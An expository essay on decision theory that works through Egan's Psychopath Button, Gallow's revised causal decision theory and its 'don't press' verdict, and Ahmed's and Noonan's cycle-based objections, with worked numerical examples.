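# Gallow's "Escaping the Cycle" and Egan's Psychopath Button

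## The Psychopath Button and why causal decision theory changes its advice

The Psychopath Button is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what a person wants and believes. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he thinks that only a psychopath would press it, and he does not want to die. Philosophers discuss the case mainly as an objection to causal decision theory, the view that you should do whatever you expect to bring about the best results. On the orthodox version of the theory, Paul should press while he expects not to, but should refrain once he intends to press.

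The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has proposed a revised causal theory whose advice doesn't change while Paul deliberates. Its advice is not to press the button, provided that Paul would lose more by dying than he would gain from a world without psychopaths.

Neither of Gallow's main papers on the subject contains the verdict "don't press". *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (Gallow 2020) states the theory and tries it on a series of other puzzles. *Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow 2022) defends the theory, and a weaker principle that several rival causal theories share, against a problem about preferences that run in a circle among three options. Both papers mention the source of the button only in a footnote, so the verdict has to be calculated from the formula Gallow published. The reason for wanting a new formula is how the old one handles Paul's case.

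### Egan's case

The button comes from Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), which credits the idea to the philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell. In the example, Paul thinks it would be much better to live in a world with no psychopaths. He is also "quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button", and he very strongly prefers living alongside psychopaths to dying. Egan asks readers to set their theories aside and say whether they would press the button in Paul's place.

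Pressing the button gives Paul evidence that he is a psychopath, and therefore that the button will kill him. Pressing does not make him a psychopath, because he already was or wasn't one before he pressed.

Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press, on the general principle that it is irrational to choose whichever of two options you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. Options are the acts open to you in a decision, so Paul's are pressing and refraining. If Paul presses, he should be confident that he is a psychopath, and therefore that pressing will kill him. Egan argues that causal decision theory still endorses pressing, and that a correct theory of rational choice would not endorse an irrational act.

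Egan qualifies the principle in a footnote, noting that an option that will probably turn out badly can still be worth choosing if the unlikely good outcome is good enough. So whether Paul should refuse to press the button depends on the stakes, and Egan gives no figures for them.

Egan presents the button alongside a second case, the Murder Lesion, in which Mary is deciding whether to shoot a man called Alfred. She is a good shot, but she knows that most people who try to shoot someone have a brain lesion that spoils their aim at the critical moment. Egan concedes that some people don't find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot, but reports that "pretty much everyone" finds it clearly irrational for Paul to press the button. This is an impression from conversations and seminars, and it doesn't settle what a theory ought to do. It does explain why the button, rather than the lesion, became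 the case that people argue about.

### Two theories and one formula

Philosophers usually explain causal decision theory by contrast with its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), which says that you should choose the option you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. The standard case that separates the two is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version Gallow uses in 2022, you may take one of two boxes, L or M, and someone has already predicted your choice with 90% reliability. If the prediction was L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M; if it was M, there is nothing in L and $10 in M. You would expect $90 on learning that you took L but only $20 on learning that you took M, so according to EDT you should take L. Causal decision theorists object that M holds $10 more than L whatever the prediction was, and that your choice cannot change what is in the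 boxes. Gallow illustrates this with an orphan, Oliver, who will receive the winnings and can see into both boxes. Oliver will beg you to take M whatever he sees, but if you follow EDT you will refuse, even though you care only about his welfare.

The disagreement comes down to one term in a formula. Call a way the world may be that your choice cannot affect a state: the contents of the boxes, say, or whether Paul is a psychopath. Write D(X and K) for how desirable it is to choose option X in state K, and P for your probabilities. EDT ranks options by

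D(X) = Σ P(K | X) × D(X and K)

where the sum runs over the states and P(K | X) is the probability of state K given that you choose X. Orthodox causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by utility:

U(X) = Σ P(K) × D(X and K)

CDT differs only in using P(K) instead of P(K | X). You weight each state by how probable you now think it is, without treating your choice as evidence about which state you are in. Weighting states this way gets you the extra $10 in Newcomb's problem.

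Egan argues that the same change causes the trouble with the button. Under EDT, Paul should not press, since pressing would be terrible news about himself. Egan still rejects EDT because of cases like the Smoking Lesion. In that case, Susan likes smoking and knows that it is correlated with cancer only because one underlying condition tends to cause both. Under EDT, she should give up smoking to avoid the bad news, even though quitting would not improve her health. Egan finds that plainly wrong. Egan therefore objects to both theories, but regretfully admits to having no replacement.

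### The button in numbers

To work out what CDT advises Paul to do, we can use illustrative figures, which do not come from Egan or Gallow. In this example, pressing is worth −100 if Paul is a psychopath, because he dies, and +10 if he is not. Refraining changes nothing, so it is worth 0 in either state. The probability that Paul is a psychopath is 95% given that he presses and 5% given that he refrains.

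Let q be Paul's option probability for pressing, that is, how likely he thinks it is that he will press. His current probability of being a psychopath is then an average of the 95% and the 5%, weighted by how likely he is to do each thing:

P(psychopath) = 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

Put this into the utility formula:

U(press) = −100 × (0.05 + 0.9q) + 10 × (0.95 − 0.9q) = 4.5 − 99q

The utility of refraining is 0 whatever q is. So under CDT, Paul should press when 4.5 − 99q is positive, which means q is below 1/22 (about 4.5%), and refrain when q is above 1/22. At exactly 1/22, the two options tie.

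| q, probability of pressing | Probability that Paul is a psychopath | U(press) | Higher utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | +4.5 | press |
| 1% | 5.9% | +3.51 | press |
| 1/22 | 9.1% | 0 | tie |
| 50% | 50% | −45 | refrain |
| 100% | 95% | −94.5 | refrain |

Paul begins almost sure that he won't press the button (q = 1%). He therefore thinks he is very probably not a psychopath, so pressing has a utility of +3.51 and CDT recommends it. Once he intends to press, he expects to press, so q rises, and the probability that he is a psychopath rises with it. Long before he is certain of pressing, the utility of pressing drops below zero and CDT recommends refraining. When he then decides to refrain, q falls back towards zero, he regains his confidence that he is not a psychopath, and CDT recommends pressing again.

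The threshold is low because Paul could lose 100 by pressing and gain only 10. Pressing stops being worthwhile once the probability that he is a psychopath reaches one in eleven, and a small suspicion that he might press is enough to raise it that far.

CDT's advice also depends on how likely Paul initially thinks he is to press. Had he begun undecided, at q = 50%, CDT would have favoured refraining first and pressing afterwards. Egan's charge that CDT endorses pressing therefore holds only if Paul starts out confident that he is not a psychopath, which on these figures means being fairly sure he won't press. Egan notices the matching condition in the Murder Lesion, where Mary's probabilities are coherent only if she thinks it less than 50% likely that she will shoot. This is not an unreasonable assumption about Paul, but it makes the charge narrower than it first looks, because CDT does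 not favour pressing when Paul knows he is about to press.

Gallow has a name for decisions with this structure. Write U_Y(X) for the utility that X would have once you had learned that you were choosing Y. A decision between two options X and Y is self-undermining if

U_X(Y) > U_X(X) and U_Y(X) > U_Y(Y)

or, in words, if each option, once chosen, has lower utility than the other. The button fits. Once Paul has chosen to press, pressing has a utility of −94.5 and refraining has 0; once he has chosen to refrain, refraining has 0 and pressing has 4.5. Newcomb's problem does not fit, although utilities shift there as well. If m is your probability of taking box M, the utility of L is 90 − 80m and the utility of M is 100 − 80m. Both fall as you become surer of taking M, but M stays $10 ahead all the way, so CDT never changes its verdict.

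### Gallow's complaint

One could defend the reversal by saying that Paul's evidence changed and that good advice should change with it. Gallow answers this in the 2020 paper with a different self-undermining decision, Death in Damascus. You must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. Death leans towards guessing Damascus. He is there with probability 90% if you go to Damascus, but is in Aleppo with probability only 60% if you go to Aleppo. If living is worth 10 and dying 0, and a is your probability of going to Aleppo, the utility of Aleppo is 9 − 5a and the utility of Damascus is 1 + 5a. According to CDT, you should go to Aleppo if a is below 4/5 and to Damascus if it is above 4/5.

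This change in advice disturbs Gallow because it is "entirely predictable". When you decide on Aleppo, you learn that Death is probably in Aleppo, and CDT treats this as a reason to reconsider, as though it were a surprise. But you could have known beforehand that deciding on Aleppo would give you that evidence. Gallow thinks a theory of rational choice should take into account all the relevant information it can before it recommends anything, and that the change shows CDT has left some out.

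The same complaint applies to Paul. He knows the 95% figure from the start, so he can work out, before he forms any intention, that intending to press would make pressing look dreadful. If that is a good reason against pressing at the end of his deliberation, it is hard to see why it should count for nothing at the beginning.

Gallow's second worry is about letting the verdict depend on option probabilities at all. Imagine two Pauls with the same desires and the same beliefs about what sort of person presses, one of whom puts his chance of pressing at 1% and the other at 50%. By CDT the first should press and the second should refrain. A defender can reply that the two men differ in a relevant way, because the second thinks he is more likely to be a psychopath. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but the difference comes entirely from their forecasts of their own behaviour, and Gallow points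 out that you can change such a forecast at will by forming an intention. The forecast may also be worthless as evidence. Gallow's example is a traveller who always follows EDT and so will go to Damascus whatever she expected of herself beforehand. Her earlier expectation is no evidence of what anyone predicted, yet in some decisions, by CDT, she would be wrong not to act on it.

Some causal decision theorists do not accept that the flip is a defect. They hold that Paul should keep deliberating until his probabilities settle at values that make the two options tie. Gallow acknowledges them in a footnote.

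Gallow's own side faces a more awkward question, because you can also predict the evidence from your choice in Newcomb's problem. You know in advance that if you take M, you will learn that it probably contains only $10. If a theory must take account of all foreseeable evidence, why not use this evidence and take L, as EDT advises? Gallow answers that only some of the evidence is relevant, and divides the news that a choice brings into two kinds. The first concerns how good the world already was before you acted, and Gallow agrees with orthodox causalists that you should ignore it when you choose. The second, improvement news, concerns how much better or worse your option makes things than the alternative would. In Newcomb's problem, choosing M or L gives you no improvement news, because you already know that M is $10 better than L. Paul's problem lies entirely in the improvement news, because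 by pressing he would learn that he is probably making things very much worse.

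## How Gallow's theory reaches "don't press", and when it would not

To measure improvement news, Gallow starts by rewriting CDT's own comparison. Under CDT you choose between options A and B by seeing which has the higher utility. You could equally ask, for each state, how much better A would make things than B would, and then average the answers using your current probabilities:

I(A, B) = Σ P(K) × [D(A and K) − D(B and K)] = U(A) − U(B)

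Rewriting the theory this way changes no verdicts, because I(A, B) is positive exactly when A has the higher utility. But the rewritten version keeps only the differences between the options, since anything good or bad that a state contains regardless of what you do appears in both terms and cancels.

Gallow then lets your choice count as evidence about those differences. If you choose A, the improvement you should expect from it is

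I_A(A, B) = Σ P(K | A) × [D(A and K) − D(B and K)] = U_A(A) − U_A(B)

where U_A is utility computed after learning that you chose A. This is A's improvement news. B's is I_B(B, A), computed after learning that you chose B. The theory ranks the two options by the difference:

N(A, B) = I_A(A, B) − I_B(B, A)

You should prefer A if N(A, B) is positive, prefer B if it is negative, and be indifferent if it is zero.

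EDT compares U_A(A) with U_B(B) instead, so it also counts evidence about how good the world already was. Suppose being a psychopath would be worth −50 to Paul whether or not he pressed. This would count against pressing under EDT, because pressing is evidence that he is a psychopath, but not under Gallow's theory, because refraining would not change whether he is one.

### The calculation for the button

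With the figures used earlier (−100 or +10 for pressing, 0 for refraining, and conditional probabilities of 95% and 5%), the improvement news is:

I_press(press, refrain) = 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5

I_refrain(refrain, press) = 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × (−10) = −4.5

N(press, refrain) = −94.5 − (−4.5) = −90

Refraining comes out ahead by 90, even though it also carries bad news. Once Paul has decided to refrain, he is 95% sure that he is not a psychopath, so he thinks pressing would probably have rid the world of psychopaths without harming him. On average, he expects to do 4.5 worse than if he had pressed. Since both options carry bad news, under Gallow's theory he should choose the one whose bad news is milder.

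This differs from Egan's argument. Taken strictly, Egan's principle against confidently making things worse also rules out refraining, because if Paul refrains, he is confident that pressing would have turned out better. Weighing the stakes, as Egan's footnote allows, doesn't change this, because refraining still falls short by 4.5. Paul has a rational choice only if we compare the sizes of the two shortfalls, as N does.

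In every self-undermining decision, as here, both options carry bad news. In Death in Damascus, the improvement news is −2 for Aleppo and −8 for Damascus, so you should go to Aleppo. Gallow also considers a happier version in which a fairy godmother has left cake in whichever city she predicted you would choose. Her predictions for each city are as reliable as Death's. Both options now carry good news, +2 for Aleppo and +8 for Damascus, so you should go to Damascus. Under CDT, you should go to Aleppo for the cake if you start out more than 80% sure that you will go there, and to Damascus if you start out less sure.

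### Why the advice does not change

The calculation doesn't use q, Paul's option probability for pressing. His probability of being a psychopath shifts as he deliberates, but his probability of being one *given that he presses* stays at 95%, because forming an intention changes how likely he is to press without changing what pressing would indicate. N(press, refrain) is therefore −90 whether q is 1% or 99%. Under CDT, by contrast, the more Paul inclines towards either option, the more he should incline towards the other, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes.

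Gallow's theory has no rule against reconsidering a decision, and doesn't need one. Paul can decide to refrain, notice that pressing now has a utility of 4.5, and deliberate again. Under CDT, that 4.5 is a new reason to press, but in Gallow's theory the original calculation already counted it against refraining, so Paul will reach the same answer.

The conditional probabilities could still change if Paul learned something about himself other than what he was going to do. Decision theorists call such clues "tickles". If Paul felt a thrill at the thought of the button, and the thrill were a sign of psychopathy, he would need to revise both the 95% and the 5%, and the verdict might change. This change would be an ordinary response to a discovery and would have no built-in tendency to reverse itself. Gallow accepts that tickles are sometimes informative but denies that they always are, partly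 because people may not be able to introspect their probabilities and desires.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, however, Gallow argues that no plausible decision theory can both keep its advice stable and satisfy Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if you would prefer an option whether you learned that some proposition was true or learned that it was false, you should prefer it now. The principle is attractive, but anyone who wants stable advice for Paul has to give it up.

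### The same rule by other routes

With two options, the formula for N can be rearranged:

N(A, B) = [U_A(A) + U_B(A)] − [U_A(B) + U_B(B)]

If you thought you were equally likely to choose A or B, the utility of A would be half of the first bracket and the utility of B would be half of the second. So Gallow's verdict always matches the one CDT would give if you assigned each option a probability of one half. In the button case, when q is 50%, pressing has a utility of −45 and refraining has a utility of 0. The difference is 45, which is half of the 90 found above.

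The theory in effect replaces Paul's forecast of his own behaviour with even odds, though he needn't believe those odds and may be almost certain that he won't press. Abelard Podgorski gives a reason for using even odds in *Tournament Decision Theory*, which adopts the same rule for two options. You can evaluate your options on the supposition that you choose A or on the supposition that you choose B, and while you are deliberating neither evaluation seems to deserve more weight. This argument relies only on the lack of a reason to favour either evaluation, but it does explain why Paul shouldn't use his forecast to weight them. With three or more options, the theory no longer matches even odds, and Gallow needs a further rule.

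Ralph Wedgwood published a theory of this family, with the same verdict on the button, seven years before Gallow's paper. *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013) takes its cue from Gandalf's remark to Frodo that we can only decide what to do with the time we are given. Wedgwood treats the state you are in as the "time" you are given. On his view, your choice should depend only on how your options compare within that state, not on whether the state is pleasant or nasty.

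Wedgwood turns this into a score. In each state, an option's score is its value minus a benchmark midway between the values of the two options. He then averages an option's scores, using the probabilities of the states given that you choose it. His stakes for the button are the ones used here, −100 and +10, but he assumes that pressing proves you are a psychopath and refraining proves you are not. Pressing then scores −50 and refraining −5, so you should not press. On the same assumptions, Gallow's formula gives −100 and −10, double Wedgwood's scores, because it measures an option's distance from the other option, which is twice its distance from the midpoint.

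Wedgwood's result depends on the benchmark. If he measured how much better each option is than the worse of the two in each state, which he calls "relief", pressing and refraining would both score zero. He thinks this measure misses an obvious reason to refrain. So Gallow claims Wedgwood's agreement on two-option choices only if the benchmark is suitable.

David James Barnett also reached the two-option rule, in *Graded Ratifiability*, which was still a manuscript when Gallow and Podgorski credited it. An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest utility once you have chosen it. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, but pressing falls short by 94.5 and refraining by only 4.5. Barnett disagrees with Gallow about choices among more than two options.

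### When the theory favours pressing

All of this depends on the stakes. Let g be what Paul would gain by pressing if he is not a psychopath, and d what he would lose if he is. Let m be the average of his two conditional probabilities of being a psychopath, which is 50% in the example. At even odds, m is simply his probability of being a psychopath, so under Gallow's theory he should press only if

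g(1 − m) > dm

When m is 50%, this reduces to g > d, so Paul should refrain as long as he would lose more by dying than he would gain from a world without psychopaths. Other values of m change the threshold. The table shows the multiple of the loss that the gain must exceed before each theory favours pressing.

| Probability of being a psychopath if he presses | Probability if he refrains | m | Gallow's theory: g/d above | EDT: g/d above |
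|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 19 |
| 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 0.83 | 9 |
| 70% | 1% | 35.5% | 0.55 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 0.34 | 1 |

Gallow's threshold is always lower than EDT's when pressing is evidence of psychopathy. EDT uses only the probability that Paul is a psychopath if he presses, while Gallow's theory averages that probability with a smaller number.

The verdict against pressing is fairly secure in the case Egan described. If the probability that Paul is a psychopath given that he presses is at least 90%, m cannot be lower than 45%, and the gain would have to be more than four-fifths of the loss before he should press. For Egan's Paul, the gain is presumably much smaller than that.

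With weaker evidence the verdict can reverse, even if dying is still the larger stake. Suppose that pressing is worth +60 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that his probability of being one is 50% if he presses and 1% if he refrains. Then:

I_press(press, refrain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 60 = −20

I_refrain(refrain, press) = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−60) = −58.4

Pressing now carries milder bad news than refraining, by 38.4, so under Gallow's theory Paul should press. But under EDT he should refrain, because pressing has an expected value of −20 given that he presses, and refraining has a value of 0. CDT favours pressing until q reaches about 74% and refraining after that, so the decision is still self-undermining.

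This is no longer quite Egan's case, because Paul is not confident that only a psychopath would press. But it shows that Gallow's theory can recommend pressing a button even when the person who presses it would then expect to regret it. The reason to press is that if Paul refrains, he will be 99% sure he has passed up a gain of 60.

### The envelope game and the riches objection

Gallow addresses a verdict of this kind in *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a dialogue between Erica, who follows EDT, and Chloe, a causalist who works her way towards Gallow's theory. In one game they discuss, you must take exactly one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if it expected you to take X. The predictions are 90% reliable.

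Gallow notes that Egan discusses similar decisions, and X corresponds to pressing the button because it is a gamble that you will probably lose if you take it. Compared with the safe $20, X offers a gain of $80 or a loss of $20, and m is 50%, so the theory favours X. Chloe concludes that you are required to take X by comparing how much money each choice squanders. People who take X get $10 on average when Y would have brought them $20, so they squander $10. People who take Y get $20 when X would have brought them $90 on average, so they squander $70.

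Erica finds this silly. Over many rounds, she takes Y and averages $20, while Chloe takes X and averages $10. Erica asks why Chloe isn't rich if she is so smart. Evidentialists have long asked the same question of people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Chloe replies that wealth is a poor guide to rationality, because some of it arrives before you choose. Inheriting a fortune doesn't make someone a wise investor. To judge investments, you need to know what the investor's choices added, and Chloe thinks the same standard applies here. The people who take Y could get $90 on average, and they leave $70 of it behind. The people who take X could never get more than $20 on average, and they leave $10 behind. She thinks the sign of rational choice is the wealth you create over the long run, and that irrational people can end up richer because they were given more to start with.

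Erica asks why earnings shouldn't just be the change in your fortune from before the choice to after it. In the version of Newcomb's problem they played, taking one box raised her fortune by a million dollars. Chloe replies with a version in which the predictor paid the million into Erica's bank account the day before, and Erica only had to decide whether to take a further $1,000. Leaving the $1,000 would then not change her fortune. The two versions seem alike in every way that matters, so a measure that gives different results for them must be wrong. Chloe's measure compares what you have with what you would have had if you had chosen otherwise, and it gives the same result in both.

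Chloe must also explain why squandering $10 is acceptable. Earlier in the dialogue, she proposed that a choice is irrational whenever you would expect the alternative to have done better. She dropped this rule because of a game with two doors, in which a predictor that is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door it expects you not to open. Opening either door squanders $60 on average, so the rule would make both choices irrational. She now thinks that squandering is forgivable when you can't avoid it, and that the fault is squandering more than you need to.

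The reply is stronger in Newcomb's problem, where an onlooker who could see into the boxes, like Oliver the orphan, would always beg you to take the extra money. Here, an onlooker who could see into the envelopes would usually urge people who take Y to take X, and people who take X to take Y. So Chloe can't appeal to what a better-informed friend would advise. She has to rely on the disputed principle that missing $70 is worse than missing $10. Erica isn't persuaded, and holds that she deserves credit for good fortune that her choice indicates, even if her choice didn't cause it.

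The envelopes also help to show why someone refuses to press the button. Many people would say they refuse because, if they pressed, they would expect to have made things worse. That reason applies equally to taking X. Someone who refuses the button and also takes the safe $20 makes the choice EDT recommends in both cases, and shares Gallow's verdict on the button but not the reason for it.

*Tournament Decision Theory* contains a more lopsided example. A very reliable predictor offers you box A or box B. If it predicted A, it put $10,000 in box A and nothing in box B. If it predicted B, it paid a million dollars into your bank account yesterday and put $1,000 in box B. You expect to gain $10,000 over the alternative by taking A but only $1,000 by taking B, so under the two-option rule you should take A, even though the people who take B end up with over a million dollars. Podgorski doubts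 that anyone could insist on B without wanting good news about things outside their control. For readers who find both choices reasonable, he also mentions a milder rule that compares improvement news only when neither option is ratifiable and lets you choose freely when both are. This rule gives the same results for the button and the envelopes, because neither decision has a ratifiable option.

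## What "Escaping the Cycle" adds when there are more than two options

Arif Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012) argues that if Paul should refuse to press the button, as the common intuition holds, then preferences must be intransitive in another case with more options. Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z. Ahmed thinks giving up transitivity is untenable, and concludes that Egan's case does not refute CDT.

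### Ahmed's second button

The other case adds a button that also kills all psychopaths. Pressing this "paid button" costs a small fee, unlike pressing Egan's "free button", but it is no evidence of being a psychopath. Ahmed restated the argument in a 2014 book, and Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents* (2021), presents it as a comparison of three choices.

If Paul can either press the paid button or do nothing, he should press the button, because he is nearly sure he isn't a psychopath and the fee is small. If he has to press one of the two buttons, a causalist will tell him to press the free one, which does the same thing without the fee whether or not he is a psychopath. So pressing the free button is better than pressing the paid one, which is better than doing nothing. By transitivity, pressing the free button is better than doing nothing, so Paul should press it in Egan's original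 case.

With the earlier figures and a fee of 1, the paid button is worth −101 if Paul is a psychopath and +9 if he isn't. Suppose his probability of being a psychopath is 5% whether he presses the paid button or refrains. Between those two options, the paid button has a utility of 3.5 and refraining has 0, whichever he chooses. The free button is worth 1 more than the paid one whether or not he is a psychopath. But Gallow's theory favours refraining over the free button by 90. Paul therefore prefers refraining to the free button, the free button to the paid button, and the paid button to refraining.

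Harold Noonan's *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option* (2015) reconstructs the argument with all three options available at once, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Refraining is still worse than pressing the paid button, and pressing the paid button is still worse than pressing the free one, because an inferior option stays inferior when another is added. So pressing the free button is rational unless every option is irrational. Removing the paid button, an inferior option, can't make pressing the free button worse than refraining, so Paul may still press it. Noonan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, and he concludes that causalists must be wrong about Newcomb's problem.

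Schwarz replies on behalf of orthodox causalists that the value of pressing the free button depends on what other options are available. If Paul follows CDT and must press one of the buttons, he should expect to press the free one and therefore to be a psychopath. If he can also refrain, he should be less sure of both. The comparisons between options therefore rely on different beliefs and can't be combined into a single ranking. Schwarz also finds the forced choice peculiar. Psychopaths die whichever button Paul presses, so it is hard to see why avoiding the fee would be a sign of psychopathy, unless psychopaths tend to follow CDT.

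This reply relies on Paul's forecast of his own choice. Gallow deliberately leaves that forecast out of his theory, so the theory needs a different reply. *Escaping the Cycle* provides one while dealing with another puzzle, and mentions Ahmed's article only in a footnote on similar decisions.

### Utility Cycle

The puzzle, which Gallow calls Utility Cycle, has three boxes, and you must take exactly one. A predictor has already put $100 in one box and a bill for $100 in another, as follows:

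| Predicted choice | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | +$100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | +$100 |
| C | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |

Whichever box you take, there is an 80% chance that the predictor expected it and a 10% chance for each of the others.

Suppose C is off the menu, although the predictor may still have wrongly expected you to take it. If a is your option probability for A, then

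U(A) = 70a − 70

U(B) = 70a

B beats A by 70 whatever a is. If you take A, there is probably $100 in B, and if you take B, there is probably a bill in A. By symmetry, C beats B when A is missing, and A beats C when B is missing.

These verdicts follow from a principle Gallow calls Minimal CDT, which is much weaker than CDT. It applies only to choices between two options, and requires you to choose an option if it would have the higher utility whichever of the two you chose. Orthodox causalists accept it, and so do Gallow, Wedgwood and Barnett.

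That matters for Ahmed's argument because a causalist who presses Egan's button to avoid a cycle of pairwise preferences (the preferences it would be rational to have if only two options were available) will run into another cycle among the boxes. With all three boxes available, orthodox CDT can still rank them without a cycle at any given moment, but the ranking depends on how likely you think you are to take each box. If you think you are most likely to take A and least likely to take C, for instance, B has the highest utility.

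### The price of the cycle

Minimal CDT appears to conflict with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an irrelevant option can't make an impermissible choice permissible. A story attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows the principle's appeal. A diner offered steak or chicken asks for steak, then switches to chicken when he hears that there is also fish. In Utility Cycle, each box is impermissible in a two-way choice against one of the others. If any box is permissible when all three are available, adding an option has made an impermissible choice permissible.

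Choosing all at once also conflicts with choosing in stages. If you may decline an option when three are available, it seems you should also be allowed to pass it up first and choose between the other two later, provided you know that you will stay rational, keep your desires and learn nothing unexpected. But if you pass up A, you know you will later choose C over B. Your initial choice is therefore effectively between A and C, so Minimal CDT requires you to take A. If your initial options were instead to take B or to choose later between A and C, the same reasoning would require you to take B.

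When you choose from all three options at once, B is either permissible or impermissible. If B is permissible, you may pass up A, so you should also be allowed to pass up A in its staged version. If B is impermissible, you may pass up B, so you should also be allowed to pass up B in its staged version. Minimal CDT forbids passing up either option in its staged version.

The conflict can also cost you money. Suppose an assistant collects the box for you, and the predictions are about which box the assistant ends up taking. You ask for A, and the assistant offers to switch to B for $60. C is no longer available. Switching has a utility of 70a − 60 and keeping A has a utility of 70a − 70, so you should pay. A similar offer would have been worth accepting whichever box you had picked, and knowing this beforehand doesn't help.

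The boxes are worth $0 on average, so you lose $60 a round. You could have asked for B at the beginning and kept it. In Newcomb's problem, causalists excuse doing worse by saying that they had less to start with. Gallow concedes that they can't say this here, because someone indifferent between the boxes would refuse to switch and would break even in the same circumstances.

### When an added option matters

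Gallow keeps both principles but applies them only when the smaller decision is a genuine part of the larger one, which isn't always the case. Suppose your boss offers you soda or beer, and you choose soda to avoid looking like a drunkard. If she also offers whiskey, you might choose beer, because beer now makes a different impression. The whiskey is relevant because it changes how soda compares with beer.

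A natural test for whether a smaller decision is part of a larger one is that the original options keep the same desirability in every state, and the states keep the same probabilities given each option. The drinks fail this test, but the boxes pass it, so Gallow adds a condition and calls the result No New Cycles. The smaller decision is part of the larger one only if none of the original options enters a cycle of pairwise preferences with an added option. Box C creates such a cycle. It also gives a new reason to prefer A to B, since A is better than C and C is better than B. The two principles therefore do not apply to Utility Cycle.

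One worry is that this exempts exactly the cases that cause trouble. Adding whiskey as an option changes what choosing a beer would signal, but adding C doesn't change the likely contents of A and B. Adding C provides a new reason only if chains of pairwise preferences can themselves provide reasons, and someone who thinks the cycle discredits those preferences need not accept that.

The principles still have some force under this condition. Gallow rejects requiring the same option probabilities in both decisions, because the principles would then never apply to anyone who gave every available option some chance. Requiring the same overall probabilities for the states would be stranger, because these probabilities change as you deliberate, so merely thinking about a decision could turn it into a different one.

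Gallow accepts the $60 loss and calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". The person who picks a box can't control the later self who decides whether to switch, so both selves may choose rationally and still lose money, just as members of a society may each act rationally and together produce a result that is bad for all of them. Someone who could bind their future self would avoid the loss. Evidentialists lose money in other sequences of choices, so the problem isn't unique to causalists.

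This is a reasonable defence of each choice, since paying $60 to switch is better than keeping A by an expected $10. But it limits the arguments causalists can make about money. Chloe, in *Riches and Rationality*, took the wealth people create over the long run as the sign of rational choice, and people who keep paying to switch create none. Gallow also accepts that causalists must give up Ian Wells's attempt to discredit EDT by showing that its followers lose money in a sequence of choices.

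### Ranking preferences by strength

No New Cycles explains why a pairwise verdict might not carry over to a larger menu, but it doesn't determine what to choose from that menu. To determine that, Gallow uses a rule from the 2020 paper, inspired by Nicolaus Tideman's method for counting votes. The agent lists every pairwise preference in order of strength, measured by N, the difference in improvement news. Starting with the strongest, the agent strikes out any preference that would complete a cycle with those already kept. Barnett, by contrast, keeps all the pairwise preferences and accepts the cycles.

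Gallow's own example has three boxes with unequal prizes. You have reason to prefer P to Q with strength 115, Q to R with strength 80, and R to P with strength 15. You discard the weakest preference, R to P, and rank the boxes P, Q, R. In Utility Cycle, all three preferences have strength 140, so the order in which you consider them is arbitrary. The theory permits any option that ranks first under at least one suitable way of breaking the tie. You may therefore take any box, and should be indifferent between them.

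Applied to Paul's two buttons, the rule gives:

| Pairwise preference | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining over the free button | 90 | keep |
| The paid button over refraining | 7 | keep |
| The free button over the paid button | 2 | strike out |

Paul should pay the fee and press the paid button. He ranks refraining second and the free button last, so his preferences among these three options are transitive. The step that fails in Noonan's reconstruction is the claim that adding an option can't make an inferior option the best choice. The free button is better than the paid one when they are Paul's only options, but the paid button is best when he can also refrain.

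So the theory answers Ahmed for any single menu, but Paul's pairwise preferences still form a cycle, and his choices now vary irregularly between menus. If the fee were 3 instead of 1, for example, the paid button would beat refraining with strength 3, and the free button would beat the paid one with strength 6. Paul would press the paid button if he could only press it or refrain. If the free button were added, he would refrain, even though he has no intention of pressing that button. This looks very much like Morgenbesser's diner, and the only defense of it is No New Cycles.

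Gallow says that cyclic preferences are irrational and perhaps impossible, because preferring one thing to another involves a robust disposition to trade for it. People in Utility Cycle are disposed to trade each box for another whenever the third is unavailable. One can deny that a disposition is robust enough to count as a preference if it depends so much on which options are available, but Ahmed could fairly say that this just relocates the intransitivity. He can't claim, though, that pressing Egan's button would remove it, since Minimal CDT produces the same pattern among the boxes.

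### The original button, with more ways to refuse

Two options can't form a cycle, so none of this changes the verdict on Egan's original button. Adding an option that creates no cycle doesn't change it either. If the fee for the paid button were 5, for example, Paul would prefer refraining to pressing either button, so he should still refrain. Even when a third option creates a cycle, Paul's preference for refraining over the free button still stands unless both of the other preferences in the cycle are at least as strong.

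The protection is most useful when the extra options are duplicates, meaning they are alike in everything you care about and are equally good evidence about the states. Gallow proves that adding or removing duplicates never changes the theory's verdict on the other options, which is not guaranteed under orthodox CDT.

Suppose Paul can refrain by leaving the room through any of 22 doors, all equally good and equally uninformative about psychopathy. If he begins by treating his 23 options as equally likely, his probability of pressing is 1/23, or about 4.3%, which is just below the threshold of 1/22. Pressing then has a utility of about +0.2, so under CDT he should press. With only one door, his probability of pressing would have been 50%, and under CDT he should have refrained. Under Gallow's theory, leaving by each door beats pressing by 90, and Paul is indifferent between the doors. An option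 that loses every pairwise comparison always ranks last under this theory, so pressing comes last however many doors there are.

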